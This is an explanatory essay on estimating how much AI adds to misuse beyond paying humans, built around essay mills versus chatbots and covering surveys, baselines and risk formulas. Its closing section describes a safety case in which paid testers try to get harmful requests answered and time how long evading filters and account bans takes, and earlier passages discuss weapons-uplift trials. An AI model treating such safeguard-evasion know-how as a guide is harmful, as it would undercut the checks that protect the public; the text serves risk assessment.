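# Estimating how much AI adds to misuse that people could already pay humans to do

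## The question and the case of contract cheating

People could do much of the harm they do with AI systems by paying another person instead. Students bought essays long before chatbots existed, and a fraudster who writes poor English could always hire someone who writes it well. A count of the harmful uses of an AI system therefore overstates what the system adds, because some of that harm would have happened anyway. The system's marginal uplift is the harm beyond what would have happened without it.

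A student has a 2,000-word history essay due on Friday. A few years ago, this student would have ordered it from an essay mill, a business that sells custom-written academic work. Now the student pastes the question into a chatbot and hands in the response. The AI saves the student some money and waiting, but the university receives one essay the student didn't write in either case, so if the harm is an unearned mark, the AI added almost none.

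A second student in the same class also pastes the question into the chatbot and hands in the result, but would otherwise have written the essay without help, perhaps badly. All of the harm in this case is new, because without the chatbot the university would have received an honest essay. The two students' conversations with the chatbot could match word for word. The students differ only in what they would have done otherwise, which chatbot logs don't record.

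Real students will often be a mixture. Suppose the first student used to buy one essay a year and now gets all ten of the year's essays from a chatbot. One of the ten replaces a purchase, and the other nine are new cheating. The displaced share is the fraction of AI misuses that would have happened anyway by another route, which here is one in ten.

Much of the disagreement over AI misuse comes from different guesses about that share. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which deals with models that anyone can download and run, makes the reassuring guess that such a model adds very little risk if people can already get the same abilities cheaply and easily elsewhere. This is true of the first student but not the second, even though the essay mill was equally cheap and accessible to both.

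Some evidence suggests that the second student is not rare. Rundle, Curtis and Clare (2019), in *Why Students Do Not Engage in Contract Cheating*, asked 1,204 students why they did not buy their work, at a time when essay mills were easy to reach. The reasons they endorsed most often were morality and wanting to learn. Students may prefer to say that conscience, rather than money, stopped them. But if their answers are even roughly right, we can infer little about who would use a service from its existence, and a chatbot could add the most cheating among students who had ruled out paying a stranger but don't see typing a question into a website as the same sort of act.

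### The terms of the comparison

A human substitute is a person or service that could have done for the misuser what the AI does. For the history essay, it might be an essay mill, a freelancer or an older sister. The baseline is the situation without the AI system being assessed. Marginal uplift is the expected harm with the AI system minus the expected harm in the baseline, across all misusers. Expected harm is the sum of the possible harms, each weighted by its probability. AI companies and policy researchers mostly call this difference "marginal risk", and in 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and co-authors built a framework around it for openly released models.

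Absolute risk is the total expected harm, whatever its cause. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. The two can also differ. At a university where many students already buy essays, the absolute risk is high, and a chatbot that only took over the essay mills' customers would add nothing to it. Percentages can hide how much harm is added. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) compares heart attacks with shark attacks. If deaths from each rose by 5%, heart attacks would account for vastly more of the extra deaths, so it makes sense to state an increase as an amount of harm.

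Marginal uplift depends on the date of the baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems and contains, for example, the tools and services of 2022, while a post-AI baseline includes the AI models already available. The distinction comes from *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, which reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. Against a pre-AI baseline, a new chatbot turned the second student's honest essay into a dishonest one. The same chatbot has close to zero marginal uplift against a post-AI baseline, because last year's chatbot would have written the essay too.

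"Uplift" on its own is ambiguous. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists contradictory uses among leading organisations: a paper from the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute applies it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. Here, capability uplift means the gain in one person's chance of success from using AI, as measured in a trial. Researchers typically give one group of participants an AI system, leave a second group with ordinary internet access, and compare how the groups do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, describes this design.

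Participants in such a control group can search the web but cannot hire anyone, so the trial compares AI with unaided effort and not with paid human help. It also doesn't measure how many people would attempt the misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes "efficacy uplift", a rise in the probability that an attack succeeds, from "volume uplift", a rise in the number of attacks that can be launched. Capability uplift covers only the first. A chatbot that writes no better than a competent ghostwriter might give the ghostwriter's paying customers no capability uplift, yet the number of dishonest essays could still rise.

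The skill floor is the least knowledge or ability a person needs to carry out the misuse, so it limits who can take part. It was always low for buying an essay, because the buyer only had to fill in a form and pay.

### How students bought essays

Contract cheating means getting a third party, usually paid, to produce work that a student submits as their own. The Canadian magazine The Walrus traces custom essay writing back to the 1930s and reports advertisements for it in student newspapers from the 1960s. The term "contract cheating" is much newer than the practice and comes from computing. Thomas Lancaster told the American radio programme The World (2020) that, while teaching computing at a university, he found that one of his students had posted a programming assignment online, where strangers were bidding to complete it.

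Clarke and Lancaster named the practice "contract cheating" in *Eliminating The Successor To Plagiarism* (2006). They had manually monitored RentACoder, a site where people hired programmers for legitimate projects and students could just as easily post coursework. They identified 236 contract cheaters, over half of whom had previously requested between two and seven pieces of work. Some accounts seemed to belong to agencies that took in students' assignments and passed them on to cheaper programmers. Clarke and Lancaster's definition required payment, but usage has since loosened. *Contracting to Cheat in Higher Education* (2022), guidance from Britain's Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education, also counts unpaid work by friends and family.

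It is hard to say which students buy assignments. Awdry and Ives (2022), in *International Predictors of Contract Cheating in Higher Education*, analysed about 7,800 responses to a survey in 22 languages. Age had practically no correlation with the use of cheating sites, and other demographic traits were little better as predictors. Country, field of study and the belief that other students were cheating mattered more, though that belief accounted for only about 1.9% of the variation. The QAA's list of motives includes poor time management, weak writing skills, studying in a second language and dissatisfaction with the teaching. Most of these motives reflect pressure in a particular week, so it is difficult to tell in advance which students would have paid.

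The writers are mostly freelancers, and many live in Kenya. Lancaster (2019), in *Profiling the international academic ghost writers who are providing low-cost essays*, examined 96 providers on an online marketplace and found that most operated from there. Kingori (2021), in *Kenya's "Fake Essay" Writers and the Light they Shine*, cites conservative estimates of more than 40,000 known writers in an industry centred on Nairobi. One writer Kingori interviewed has a master's degree in public health from a British university and writes nursing papers. The BBC's *The Kenyans who are helping the world to cheat* gives the usual explanation, that Kenya has good schooling in English but few decent jobs. Writers also work elsewhere. The LSE (2017), a London university, published an account by an academic who, after months without income, searched online for "academic writer" and ended up competing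 with other academics for essay briefs.

To order an essay, a student filled in a form with the topic, length, academic level, referencing style and deadline, attached any instructions from the teacher, and paid. Staff checked that a writer could work from the brief and then listed the order. Contract writers bid for it, as a lecturer explained in The Conversation. The winner wrote the essay and uploaded it. Staff sent it back if it fell short, and the student could ask for revisions before accepting it. After that, the student only had to put their name on it. Since the text was new, software that looks for copied passages had little to find.

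In practice, the arrangement could be messier than the form suggests. EdSurge's *How the ‘Contract Cheating’ Industry Has Gotten More Aggressive in Recruiting Students* (2020) reports that freelancers on these platforms often try to win customers directly and cut the company out. They have a clear incentive, since one Kenyan writer told The World that a writer might get $6 of the $40 a page that a student pays. Another writer, Philemon, had paid $800 for someone else's account with a good rating and more than 200 completed assignments. When an American student offered only $30 for an econometrics assignment, Philemon passed it to a cheaper writer through a private Facebook account. That writer gave up a few hours before the deadline, and the site temporarily suspended Philemon's account.

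So the buyer often did not know who was writing the essay and could not be sure it would arrive. The QAA also cites reports of mills that demanded more money after a sale and threatened to expose students who refused. The baseline should include these risks. A student who switched from a mill to a chatbot avoided the fee and the risk of a missing essay or blackmail, and some students may have stayed away from mills for those reasons.

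### What the case can and cannot stand in for

Contract cheating suits the question because the human alternative to AI had public prices. Researchers also studied the market for years before chatbots could compete in it, leaving a record that few other kinds of misuse have. *Commercial Aspects Of Contract Cheating* (Clarke and Lancaster, 2013) draws on 14,438 identified attempts to cheat, collected from March 2005 onward.

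Then a nearly free alternative arrived on a known day. OpenAI launched ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and Gorichanaz (2023), in *Accused*, observed that systems of this kind make contract cheating "near-instantaneous and free". (That stretches the term a little, since a chatbot is hardly a contractor. "Contract cheating" is best kept for work by people.)

Comparing orders to English essay mills before and after ChatGPT's release does not isolate its effect. England made it an offence to provide or advertise essay-mill services in April 2022, seven months before the release, and universities were still adjusting after the pandemic had moved teaching and assessment online. A fall in orders after 2022 could be partly due to the law, the aftermath of the pandemic or ChatGPT. Chatbots also offer a wider range of help than essay mills, which deliver finished work. A chatbot will just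 as readily supply an outline, a thesis statement or a smoother version of the student's own paragraph, and some of that help has no obvious counterpart in what students used to buy.

The larger limits of this case appear when contract cheating is compared with the misuse that worries AI developers most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's danger threshold, which an AI system meets if it gives a person without expertise enough "material uplift" to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. One such attack could kill a great many people, whereas contract cheating does its harm through the number of acts. A single bought essay does little damage, though a long run of them can put an unqualified nurse on a ward. Because there are so many cases of cheating, researchers can count them before and after a change.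 Catastrophes are too rare for that, which is one reason Williams and colleagues give for why absolute risk is hard to quantify.

Essay mills were also easy to find. The lecturer in The Conversation found 25 websites in an hour that could supply a postgraduate essay the lecturer had just set. Someone who wants a nerve agent has no such market, and any expert they approach may well go to the police.

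This makes contract cheating a favorable case for the argument that misusers could have paid a human anyway. If chatbots brought in many students who would never have paid, that would be evidence against the argument where it should have been strong. If chatbots mostly took over the essay mills' customers, we could conclude little about weapons, where willing experts are scarce. Even the first result may not carry over to weapons, because a cheap new way to cheat can tempt many basically honest students who are facing a deadline. Presumably very few people would be tempted to build a weapon because it had become similarly convenient.

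## How common paid cheating was before chatbots

Any estimate of how much chatbot cheating replaces paid cheating depends on how common paid cheating was, and the rates in individual surveys run from zero to 46%. Suppose 30% of a university's students now hand in chatbot essays, including everyone who would otherwise have bought essays. Those would-be buyers make up a tenth of the group if they are 3% of all students, and half if they are 15%.

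Researchers relied on surveys because plagiarism software rarely catches a custom-written essay and neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to report the sale. Newton (2018), in *How Common Is Commercial Contract Cheating in Higher Education*, gathered English-language surveys that had asked students whether they paid for assignments. The 65 studies, going back to 1978, had 54,514 respondents, of whom 1,919 (3.52%) admitted it. In the samples from 2014 onward, the figure was 15.7%, which Newton extrapolated to 31 million students worldwide.

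*How Prevalent is Contract Cheating* (Curtis and Clare, 2017) pooled five earlier surveys, four Australian and one Iranian, and found that 3.5% of students had engaged in contract cheating. *Contract cheating*, by Bretag, Harper and colleagues, surveyed 14,086 students at eight Australian universities, and 5.78% reported something the researchers classed as contract cheating. In the 22-language survey that Awdry and Ives analysed, 7.4% of students had obtained work through websites. Including work from friends, family and other students raised the figure to 16.9%.

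All five surveys that Curtis and Clare pooled are also in Newton's list, so the two figures of 3.5% don't independently confirm each other. The pooled surveys found 48 buyers among 1,378 students, but 26 of the buyers came from one survey of Iranian postgraduates studying in a foreign language. Without that survey, the pooled rate falls to 2.1%.

By contrast, two very large North American surveys, from 2002 and 2005, pull Newton's average down. They account for nearly two-fifths of the respondents and had rates of only 1% and 0.3%. Without them, the average rises to about 5%. But the median sample also had a rate of 3.5%, so the 3.5% average is a fair summary of the surveys, though not necessarily of how common paid cheating was among students.

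### The jump after 2014

The 15.7% figure should be interpreted more cautiously than it usually is. Newton's appendix lists only 12 samples from 2014 onward, with 2,369 students in total, about two-thirds of them in Turkey, Iran, Ethiopia, Ghana, Saudi Arabia, Georgia or the Philippines. The rate was 45.8% in a Ghanaian sample of 120 students and 26.7% in an Ethiopian sample of 352. It was 3.4% in the only Australian sample and 0.9% in the only American one, even though the American question also covered selling essays and passing on exam papers or class notes.

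Most of the larger early surveys came from North America, so the apparent rise over time partly reflects a change in which countries were surveyed. Newton acknowledges this and suggests that paying for work may always have been more common outside North America. Other kinds of cheating also rose in the same surveys, which could mean that students were cheating more or had become more willing to admit it. The four Australian surveys in Curtis and Clare, which span 2004 to 2014, don't show a clear rise. Their rates were 2.8%, 3.3%, 0.3% and 3.4%, but each is based on one to twelve buyers, so a rise could easily have gone undetected.

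Geography doesn't explain all the differences in cheating rates. In a German sample of only 72 students, 22% admitted paying others to do their homework. Still, Australian surveys of almost any date would give a better starting point for estimating the baseline at an Australian university than the worldwide figure for recent years.

### Why the surveys disagree

Much of the remaining variation in estimates comes from what researchers counted. Bretag and colleagues asked about seven kinds of outsourcing. Of their respondents, 27.2% had given someone else a completed assignment, but only 2.2% had obtained one to hand in as their own. Among the students they classed as cheating, 13.3% had exchanged money for an assignment. That is about 0.8% of everyone surveyed, far below the 5.78% that other papers quote.

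The 7.4% figure from the 22-language survey is similarly broad. Awdry and Ives explain that students could report getting work from a site for money, in exchange for a document, or for free, so a student who downloaded someone's old essay without paying would count.

There is some evidence that the wording matters less than this suggests. In 19 of the samples that Newton reviewed, the question also covered unpaid work, for example by asking about a paper the student had "purchased or obtained". Newton found no significant difference between the rates in these samples and the rates in samples where the question specified payment. But rates varied greatly by country, and a comparison this rough could easily miss a real effect of wording.

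Payments are the right thing to count when estimating how much business chatbots could take from essay mills. For estimating marginal uplift, the 16.9% figure is better, because a student whose older sister would have written the essay also had a human substitute for a chatbot, though the figure combines very different kinds of help.

Surveys also cover different periods. Curtis and Clare used a question about whether students had ever bought an essay, which might cover a few months for a first-year student and five years for a postgraduate. In their Australian samples, postgraduates made up 8.6% of respondents and 18.2% of buyers (four people). Other researchers asked only about the past year, and some found rates just as high. Curtis and Clare suspected that the same students were buying year after year, which would make the two kinds of rate similar.

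A later Australian survey found rates of 1.8% for "ever" and 0.7% for the past year. If that gap is typical, the earlier match probably resulted more from differences between the samples than from repeat customers. In that case, comparing a year of chatbot use with an "ever" figure would also make the baseline more than twice as high as the past-year figure.

Surveys may also undercount cheating because of who answers them. In 50 of the 71 samples that Newton reviewed, researchers took whichever students volunteered. Only 39 samples had enough information to calculate a response rate, and across those, about 6% of eligible students responded. Newton argues that the students who didn't respond were more likely to have cheated, partly because survey volunteers tend to be older, female and well educated, while cheats tend to be young and male. That reason looks weaker now, since Awdry and Ives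 found that such traits hardly predicted the use of cheating sites. Newton's other reason is more convincing, which is that students who have done something that could end their degree have good reason to ignore a questionnaire about it.

Of the 10,495 students who opened the 22-language survey, about 7,800 answered the questions on cheating sites. Some respondents passed the survey on to people they knew. If students who cheat tend to be friends with each other, this could have made the reported cheating rate too high or too low, depending on whose friends got the link.

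Students who do answer may still lie. In 38 of Newton's 71 samples, the researchers did not report making it clear that answers were anonymous, and in some cases staff at the students' own university handed out and collected the questionnaires. Newton also describes an experiment in which Rigby and colleagues (2015) gave 90 British undergraduates eight hypothetical chances to buy an essay, varying factors such as price, quality and penalty. Half were willing to buy at least once, and seven were willing every time. Agreeing to buy a hypothetical essay is much easier than ordering a real one, so these figures don't show how many students bought essays. But they do suggest that more students were interested than the few percent who admit to buying in surveys.

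### Rewarding truthful answers

Guy Curtis and co-authors (2022) tried to measure how much students underreport paid cheating. They surveyed 4,098 students at six Australian universities and six independent colleges. They gave some students ordinary survey instructions and told others that truthful answers would increase the researchers' donations to charity.

The researchers couldn't check which answers were true, so they used a scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum, which the MIT economist Drazen Prelec developed. According to Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats ‘the tip of the iceberg’*, an answer earns a high honesty score if it is more common than people predicted. Each student therefore has to answer the question and also estimate how other students will answer it.

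Suppose students predict, on average, that 2% will admit to buying an essay, but 4% do. In Prelec's formula, the main part of the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual share to the predicted share. Students who answer "yes" therefore get log(4/2), or about 0.69, and those who answer "no" get log(96/98), or about −0.02.

This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own behaviour as evidence about everyone else's. A student who has bought essays will usually think buying is more common than other students realise, and so will expect "yes" to be more common than predicted, while a student who has never bought one will expect the same of "no". Each therefore expects to do best by telling the truth. The assumption that people generalise from themselves seems reasonable here, since Awdry and Ives also found that users of cheating sites gave higher estimates of how many others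 used them, although the link was weak. Presumably few students worked through the logic, but the promise that honesty would be rewarded may have been enough.

With the reward, 2.46 times as many students admitted submitting ghostwritten work. The researchers also estimated how many had done so, including those who wouldn't admit it. In the Universitas interview *Guy Curtis*, Curtis describes combining three figures: how many students say they cheat this way, how many they think others do, and how many of those cheaters they think would admit it. For example, if 3% admit to buying work and students guess that only 40% of buyers would admit it, the implied rate is 3% divided by 0.4, or 7.5%.

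An estimated 7.9% of students had bought an assignment from a commercial service and submitted it. Ordinary surveys in Australia had suggested about 2%. An estimated 11.4% had submitted ready-made work from commercial file-sharing sites.

The rise in admissions is better evidence than the 7.9%, which depends on students' guesses about what their classmates do in secret and how candid they would be about it. Students could be badly wrong about both. A few students may have said whatever they thought would score well, but an increase that large is hard to explain unless ordinary surveys miss more than half of buyers. Multiplying the 2% from ordinary surveys by 2.46 gives about 5%, without relying on students' guesses about their classmates.

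### Counting essay mills instead of students

In *An International Comparison of Discipline Integration of the Commercial Contract Cheating Industry*, Lancaster and Salasevicius (2023) looked at the sellers. They combined subjects, types of assignment and words such as "buy" or "help" into 1,008 phrases. On 4 September 2020, they searched Google for each phrase for locations in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, making 4,032 searches. A machine-learning model that had been 94% accurate on test pages labelled 49% of the 41,401 first-page results as essay mills, with 1,192 different mills among them.

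Half of the simulated searches included "buy" or "writing service", terms that suggest the student was already looking for an essay mill. Mills made up 61% of the results for those searches and 37% for the rest. Even when the search named only an assignment, with or without a subject, 20% of the results were mills, although the student might only have wanted advice about a dissertation.

None of this shows how many students bought anything. The 49% is a share of the places on a results page, and it would be the same however many students clicked on those links. Mills compete for these places, and one business can run several sites under different names. Rundle and colleagues put use at only about 3% of students even though essay mills were widely available, and Groves and Nagy (2022), in *Meaningful crime prevention or just an 'Act'*, also caution that easier access may not lead to more cheating.

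Customer numbers can overstate how many people paid for work. For *Contract cheating* (Hill, Mason and Dunn, 2021), one author posed as a student and visited My Assignment Help, the essay mill that appeared most often in Lancaster and Salasevicius's searches. The site assigned the author user number 419,705, which would suggest that almost half a million people had used it since 2007. But that count includes the author, and others may have signed up for a quote without buying anything. Even if every user had been a buyer, they would have amounted to about 0.2% of the world's students in 2014.

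Revenue at least comes from actual purchases. Newton cites a 2014 estimate that the essay industry took in more than $100 million a year. That is hard to reconcile with 31 million buyers, because it comes to about $3 each, when a single page could cost $40. Not every buyer would have bought in a given year, and the revenue figure is a minimum that may leave out freelancers and classmates paid in cash. Even so, most of those 31 million students could have been essay-mill customers only if the industry was many times larger than the estimate.

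### Students are not assignments

A survey counts a student once whether they bought one essay or a whole degree. Among the 48 buyers in Curtis and Clare's data, 18 had bought once, 19 had bought two or three times, nine had bought four to seven times, and two had bought more than seven times. Taking the lowest number in each band gives a total of at least 108 purchases. The 11 students who bought four or more times account for 52 of these.

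If each of the 1,378 students had handed in 20 assignments by then, which is an assumed but plausible number, those 108 purchases would be 0.4% of the total, even though 3.5% of students had paid for work. Both percentages depend on students having told the truth.

Business records also show that students who buy work often do so more than once. In 2014 journalists exposed MyMaster, an essay mill that served students in Australia. Curtis and Clare report that at the university with the most orders, 43 students placed 128 orders, or about three each. Counting each order as a different student would put the share of students who bought at 0.3%, about three times too high. Repeat buying looks even more common on the site for hiring programmers that Clarke and Lancaster monitored, where only 8.1% of the contract cheaters had made just one request, although some of those accounts probably belonged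 to agencies.

The share of chatbot essays that replace purchased ones has to be calculated by counting assignments rather than students. Counting students would treat every chatbot essay by a former buyer as a replaced purchase, even if that student had bought only one.

### A range to carry forward

The best evidence is from Australia, where about 2% of students admit in ordinary surveys to having ever paid for an assignment they handed in. The estimate rises to about 5% when students are rewarded for answering honestly, and to about 8% when their guesses about one another are added. For Australia, and with less confidence for similar university systems, an assessor could use a range of 2% to 8%, with 5% as a working figure. In countries such as Turkey or Ghana, the range should start from local surveys, several of which found rates above 20%, though in small samples. Including unpaid help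 from friends and family would require a higher figure, perhaps as high as the 16.9% in the 22-language survey.

Most comparisons with chatbots will cover a single year, but the 2% to 8% range counts students who have ever bought work. In the Australian survey that asked about both, about two-fifths of those who had ever bought work had done so in the past year. If that ratio holds elsewhere, roughly 1% to 3% of students bought work in a given year. Bought work probably made up around 1% of assignments or less.

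## Choosing a baseline and calculating the difference

Surveys of paid cheating cover only part of the baseline for a new chatbot, because a student without it could also copy from a website or use a different chatbot. The estimated uplift depends heavily on which alternatives the baseline includes.

Suppose a university has 10,000 students, 350 of whom buy work in a normal year. A company releases a new chatbot, and 1,200 students use it to cheat. Suppose we also know that, before chatbots existed, 150 of these students would have bought work, 300 would have copied from websites and 750 would have done the work themselves. For simplicity, we measure harm as the number of students who cheat.

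### What to compare the chatbot with

If students had only their notes and textbooks, none of the 1,200 would have cheated, so the uplift is 1,200. Each later row of the table adds one more alternative. The last two rows assume that only a few of the students who had resisted the other chatbots cheat with the new one.

| What students could use instead | How many of the 1,200 would have cheated anyway | Uplift |
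|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,200 |
| Web search | 300 | 900 |
| Web search and hired writers | 450 | 750 |
| All of these and last year's chatbots | 1,150 | 50 |
| All of these and competitors' current chatbots | 1,190 | 10 |

The rows are cumulative because people keep their existing options when they gain new ones. A baseline of hired writers alone would give an uplift of 1,050, but that figure would apply only to students who can order an essay from Nairobi and can't search the web.

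A baseline of no help is mostly useful as an upper limit. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) asks organisations that want to replace a work process, such as reviewing grant applications, to report the difference against each declared baseline, which might be people alone, an earlier system or no system. Assessors of misuse could do the same, so that a reader who sees both 750 and 10 can at least tell that the gap comes from the other chatbots.

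According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), trials usually use web search as the baseline, although researchers don't always state it. This baseline is getting harder to maintain because search engines now show AI-written answers, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants in the group without AI may also use a chatbot at home after the session. Some developers therefore limit that group to something like "2023 level online resources". If the group still gets help from AI, the trial will tend to understate how much AI adds.

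Even with a clean comparison group, the result depends on what the researchers measure, because a gain in planning may disappear when people have to carry out the plan. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes two biology trials with different results. In one, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants worked in a laboratory, and AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a series of steps.

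The 4.7 is also a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so the success rate it implies with AI depends on the baseline. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% with AI, compared with about 9% if 2% had succeeded.

Assessors seem more likely to leave out a hired human than any other baseline. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, recommends accounting for the alternatives misusers already have, "such as existing models or other digital tools", but doesn't mention people they could pay. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists human performance among the many baselines developers use, but that comparison shows whether a model is as good as an expert, not whether a misuser could find an expert willing to help. A model that is less capable than any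 virologist could still add risk if no virologist would agree to help.

Only 150 of the 1,200 students would have paid an essay mill. An assessor who counted all 1,200 as customers, because any of them could have ordered an essay, would wrongly find no uplift.

Older and competing models are a natural baseline for a company about to release a model. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss, for example, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained versions of it for misuse and compared them with existing open and closed models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* says this comparison can be valuable but warns that total risk could grow quickly if the only test for each new model is whether it is about as dangerous as the last.

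The right baseline depends on the decision. A university deciding whether chatbots as a whole justify a return to supervised exams should compare the present with a world that has websites and ghostwriters but no chatbots, which gives a difference of 750. For a company deciding whether to release one more chatbot, the relevant difference is 10, because students will use other chatbots if it doesn't release its own. Both numbers are correct, but giving the university the company's number would seriously mislead it.

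The assessor also has to say who the misuser is. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift "not well defined" in general but finds it becomes clearer once researchers describe a person with particular motives and resources. For example, a student with $400 and a week has a different baseline from a student with no money and a deadline at midnight.

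### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) breaks the comparison into six steps, adapted from a method that computer-security specialists use to think through possible attacks. The steps were meant for open models but work just as well for essays.

1. Identify the threat. The assessor names the misuse, explains how someone would carry it out, and describes the likely misusers and their resources. Here, students who are short of time paste an essay question into a chatbot and hand in the result.
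2. Establish the existing risk. This is the amount of harm that occurs without the model, so the assessor needs to know how many students already buy or copy their work.
3. Describe the existing defences. Universities have plagiarism software, supervised exams and teachers who know how their students write, and some countries have laws against essay mills.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Given the existing harm and defences, the assessor asks whether the model adds anything. A chatbot gives students who used to copy from websites a way around plagiarism software, which the essay mills' customers already had.
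5. Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk. A university could replace some essays with oral exams, for instance. AI may also help the defenders.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. An estimate for essays might assume that students answered surveys honestly and that next year's chatbots will be no harder to recognise.

Kapoor and colleagues mostly have existing technology in mind as the baseline, but they allow others, including hypothetical ones. An assessor might compare an open release with offering the same model only through the company's own servers. In that case, they say, the assessor should check how well the company's safeguards work rather than assume that the restricted version is safe.

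They used the steps to grade seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and marked each step as complete, partial or missing. Six of the seven were incomplete. The exception was a study by Thiel and colleagues of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. It measured the existing level, finding that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums it studied, and traced most of the computer-generated material to one family of open models.

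The results were worst on the fourth step, where four of the studies contained no evidence of marginal risk and two contained only some. In a study of disinformation, for example, Musser showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but didn't examine whether propagandists wanted more text or whether the text would influence anyone. The study also left out the cost of distribution, such as the cost of running fake accounts that a social media company won't remove. Kapoor and colleagues think distribution is likely to cost much more than writing. Similarly, a university can't work out how many more dishonest essays it will receive just from knowing that a chatbot writes essays for free.

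Another of the studies, by Gopal and colleagues, examined biological weapons but did not compare the model's answers with information already widely available online. Without that comparison, a study can count a correct answer as uplift even when the user could easily have found the same information without AI.

Kapoor and colleagues stress that the six incomplete studies aren't necessarily flawed. The studies just don't show, on their own, that open models add risk. Kapoor and colleagues didn't require the studies to have compared open models with anything, so some fell short of a standard they had never set out to meet. And one study for each kind of misuse is too few to say how common the problem is. It does seem to have lasted, since the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, says that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing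 alternatives.

The steps are a checklist for making an argument and don't produce a number. Kapoor and colleagues applied them to two cases and judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws and considerable for making fake sexual images, but these ratings are hard to compare with a threshold or with each other. The researchers also acknowledge that the framework can't be used to weigh a model's risks against its benefits and doesn't cover kinds of misuse nobody has thought of yet.

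### Attempts, success and harm

To put a number on the difference, an assessor can split harm into three factors:

uplift = N₁·s₁·h₁ − N₀·s₀·h₀

N is the number of attempts at the misuse, s is the share of attempts that succeed, and h is the average harm from a success. The factors marked 1 describe the world with the AI system, and those marked 0 describe the baseline. For essays, N could be the number of dishonest essays students hand in, s the share teachers accept as genuine, and h the average harm of an undeserved mark.

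Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use nearly the same formula but split N into the number of misusers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. They do this because AI could affect the two separately, by attracting new people and by letting everyone work faster. They first estimate the baseline from past cases and historical rates, then ask experts how each factor would change if misusers had an AI system able to solve test tasks up to a certain difficulty. The experts give a best guess and a range for each factor, and a computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a range for the total harm.

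Because the estimate depends on the baseline, Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice a bad one. They asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 baseline probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the supporting reasoning. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of past cases to compare against.

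*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by the same research group, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and found that no single factor accounted for most of the added harm. This is a problem for anyone who relies on trials of capability uplift, because such trials measure only the change in s.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without chatbots 100 students hand in a dishonest essay and half of them get away with it, which makes 50 successes. A chatbot raises the success rate of these students to 60%. A trial would detect this improvement and give an estimated uplift of 10 successes. But the chatbot also attracts 300 students who wouldn't have cheated before. They are careless and only 20% of them succeed, which adds 60 successes. The total is now 120 and the uplift is 70, seven times the trial's estimate.

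Every student who cheated before has become better at it, and students are getting more than twice as many undeserved marks. But the average success rate has fallen from 50% to 30%, because most of the cheats are now beginners. A university that looked only at this rate would wrongly conclude that cheating had become harder.

The three factors can be hard to estimate. Universities can find out roughly how many students cheat, but for rare crimes N₀ may be close to zero, and experts may disagree about it by a factor of ten or more. The formula at least lets them see which estimate they disagree about. Two people who both expect an uplift of 70 may do so for different reasons, so a trial might change one person's mind while the other would need to see a survey.

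### A model based on time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed way to calculate uplift. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in this paper is for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help beginners cause large-scale harm. To prevent this, the developer relies on safeguards such as filters, account bans and training the assistant to refuse.

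The model treats time as the cost of misuse. Experts estimate how long people would be willing to spend on an attempt, since some will give up much earlier than others. They also estimate a success curve, which gives the chance of success after any given amount of time. Combining the two gives the chance that an average attempt succeeds, and multiplying this by the number of attempts and the damage from each success gives the yearly risk:

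R = a·D·∫ p(t)·f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the success curve, and f(t) is the distribution of the time people invest. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

The developer needs a separate success curve for each situation. Experts estimate one for people without the assistant and, with the help of capability tests, another for people whose assistant has no safeguards and answers everything. To get the curve for the safeguarded assistant, the developer pays testers to try to get harmful requests answered and records how long this takes, adding time whenever the safeguards would have banned a tester's account. If getting past the safeguards adds two weeks to four weeks of work, then six weeks with the safeguarded assistant gives the same chance of success as four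 weeks with the unsafeguarded one.

For example, suppose there are 100 attempts a year, and half of the people give up after three weeks and half after six. Without the assistant, the chance of success rises by one percentage point a week, so we expect 1.5 successes from the first half and 3 from the second, or 4.5 in total. An assistant without safeguards doubles the weekly gain, which raises the total to 9. If getting past safeguards takes up a third of everyone's time, the first half have two weeks left to work on the attempt itself and the second half have four, so the total is 6. The assistant's uplift is therefore 1.5 successes a year with safeguards and 4.5 without them.

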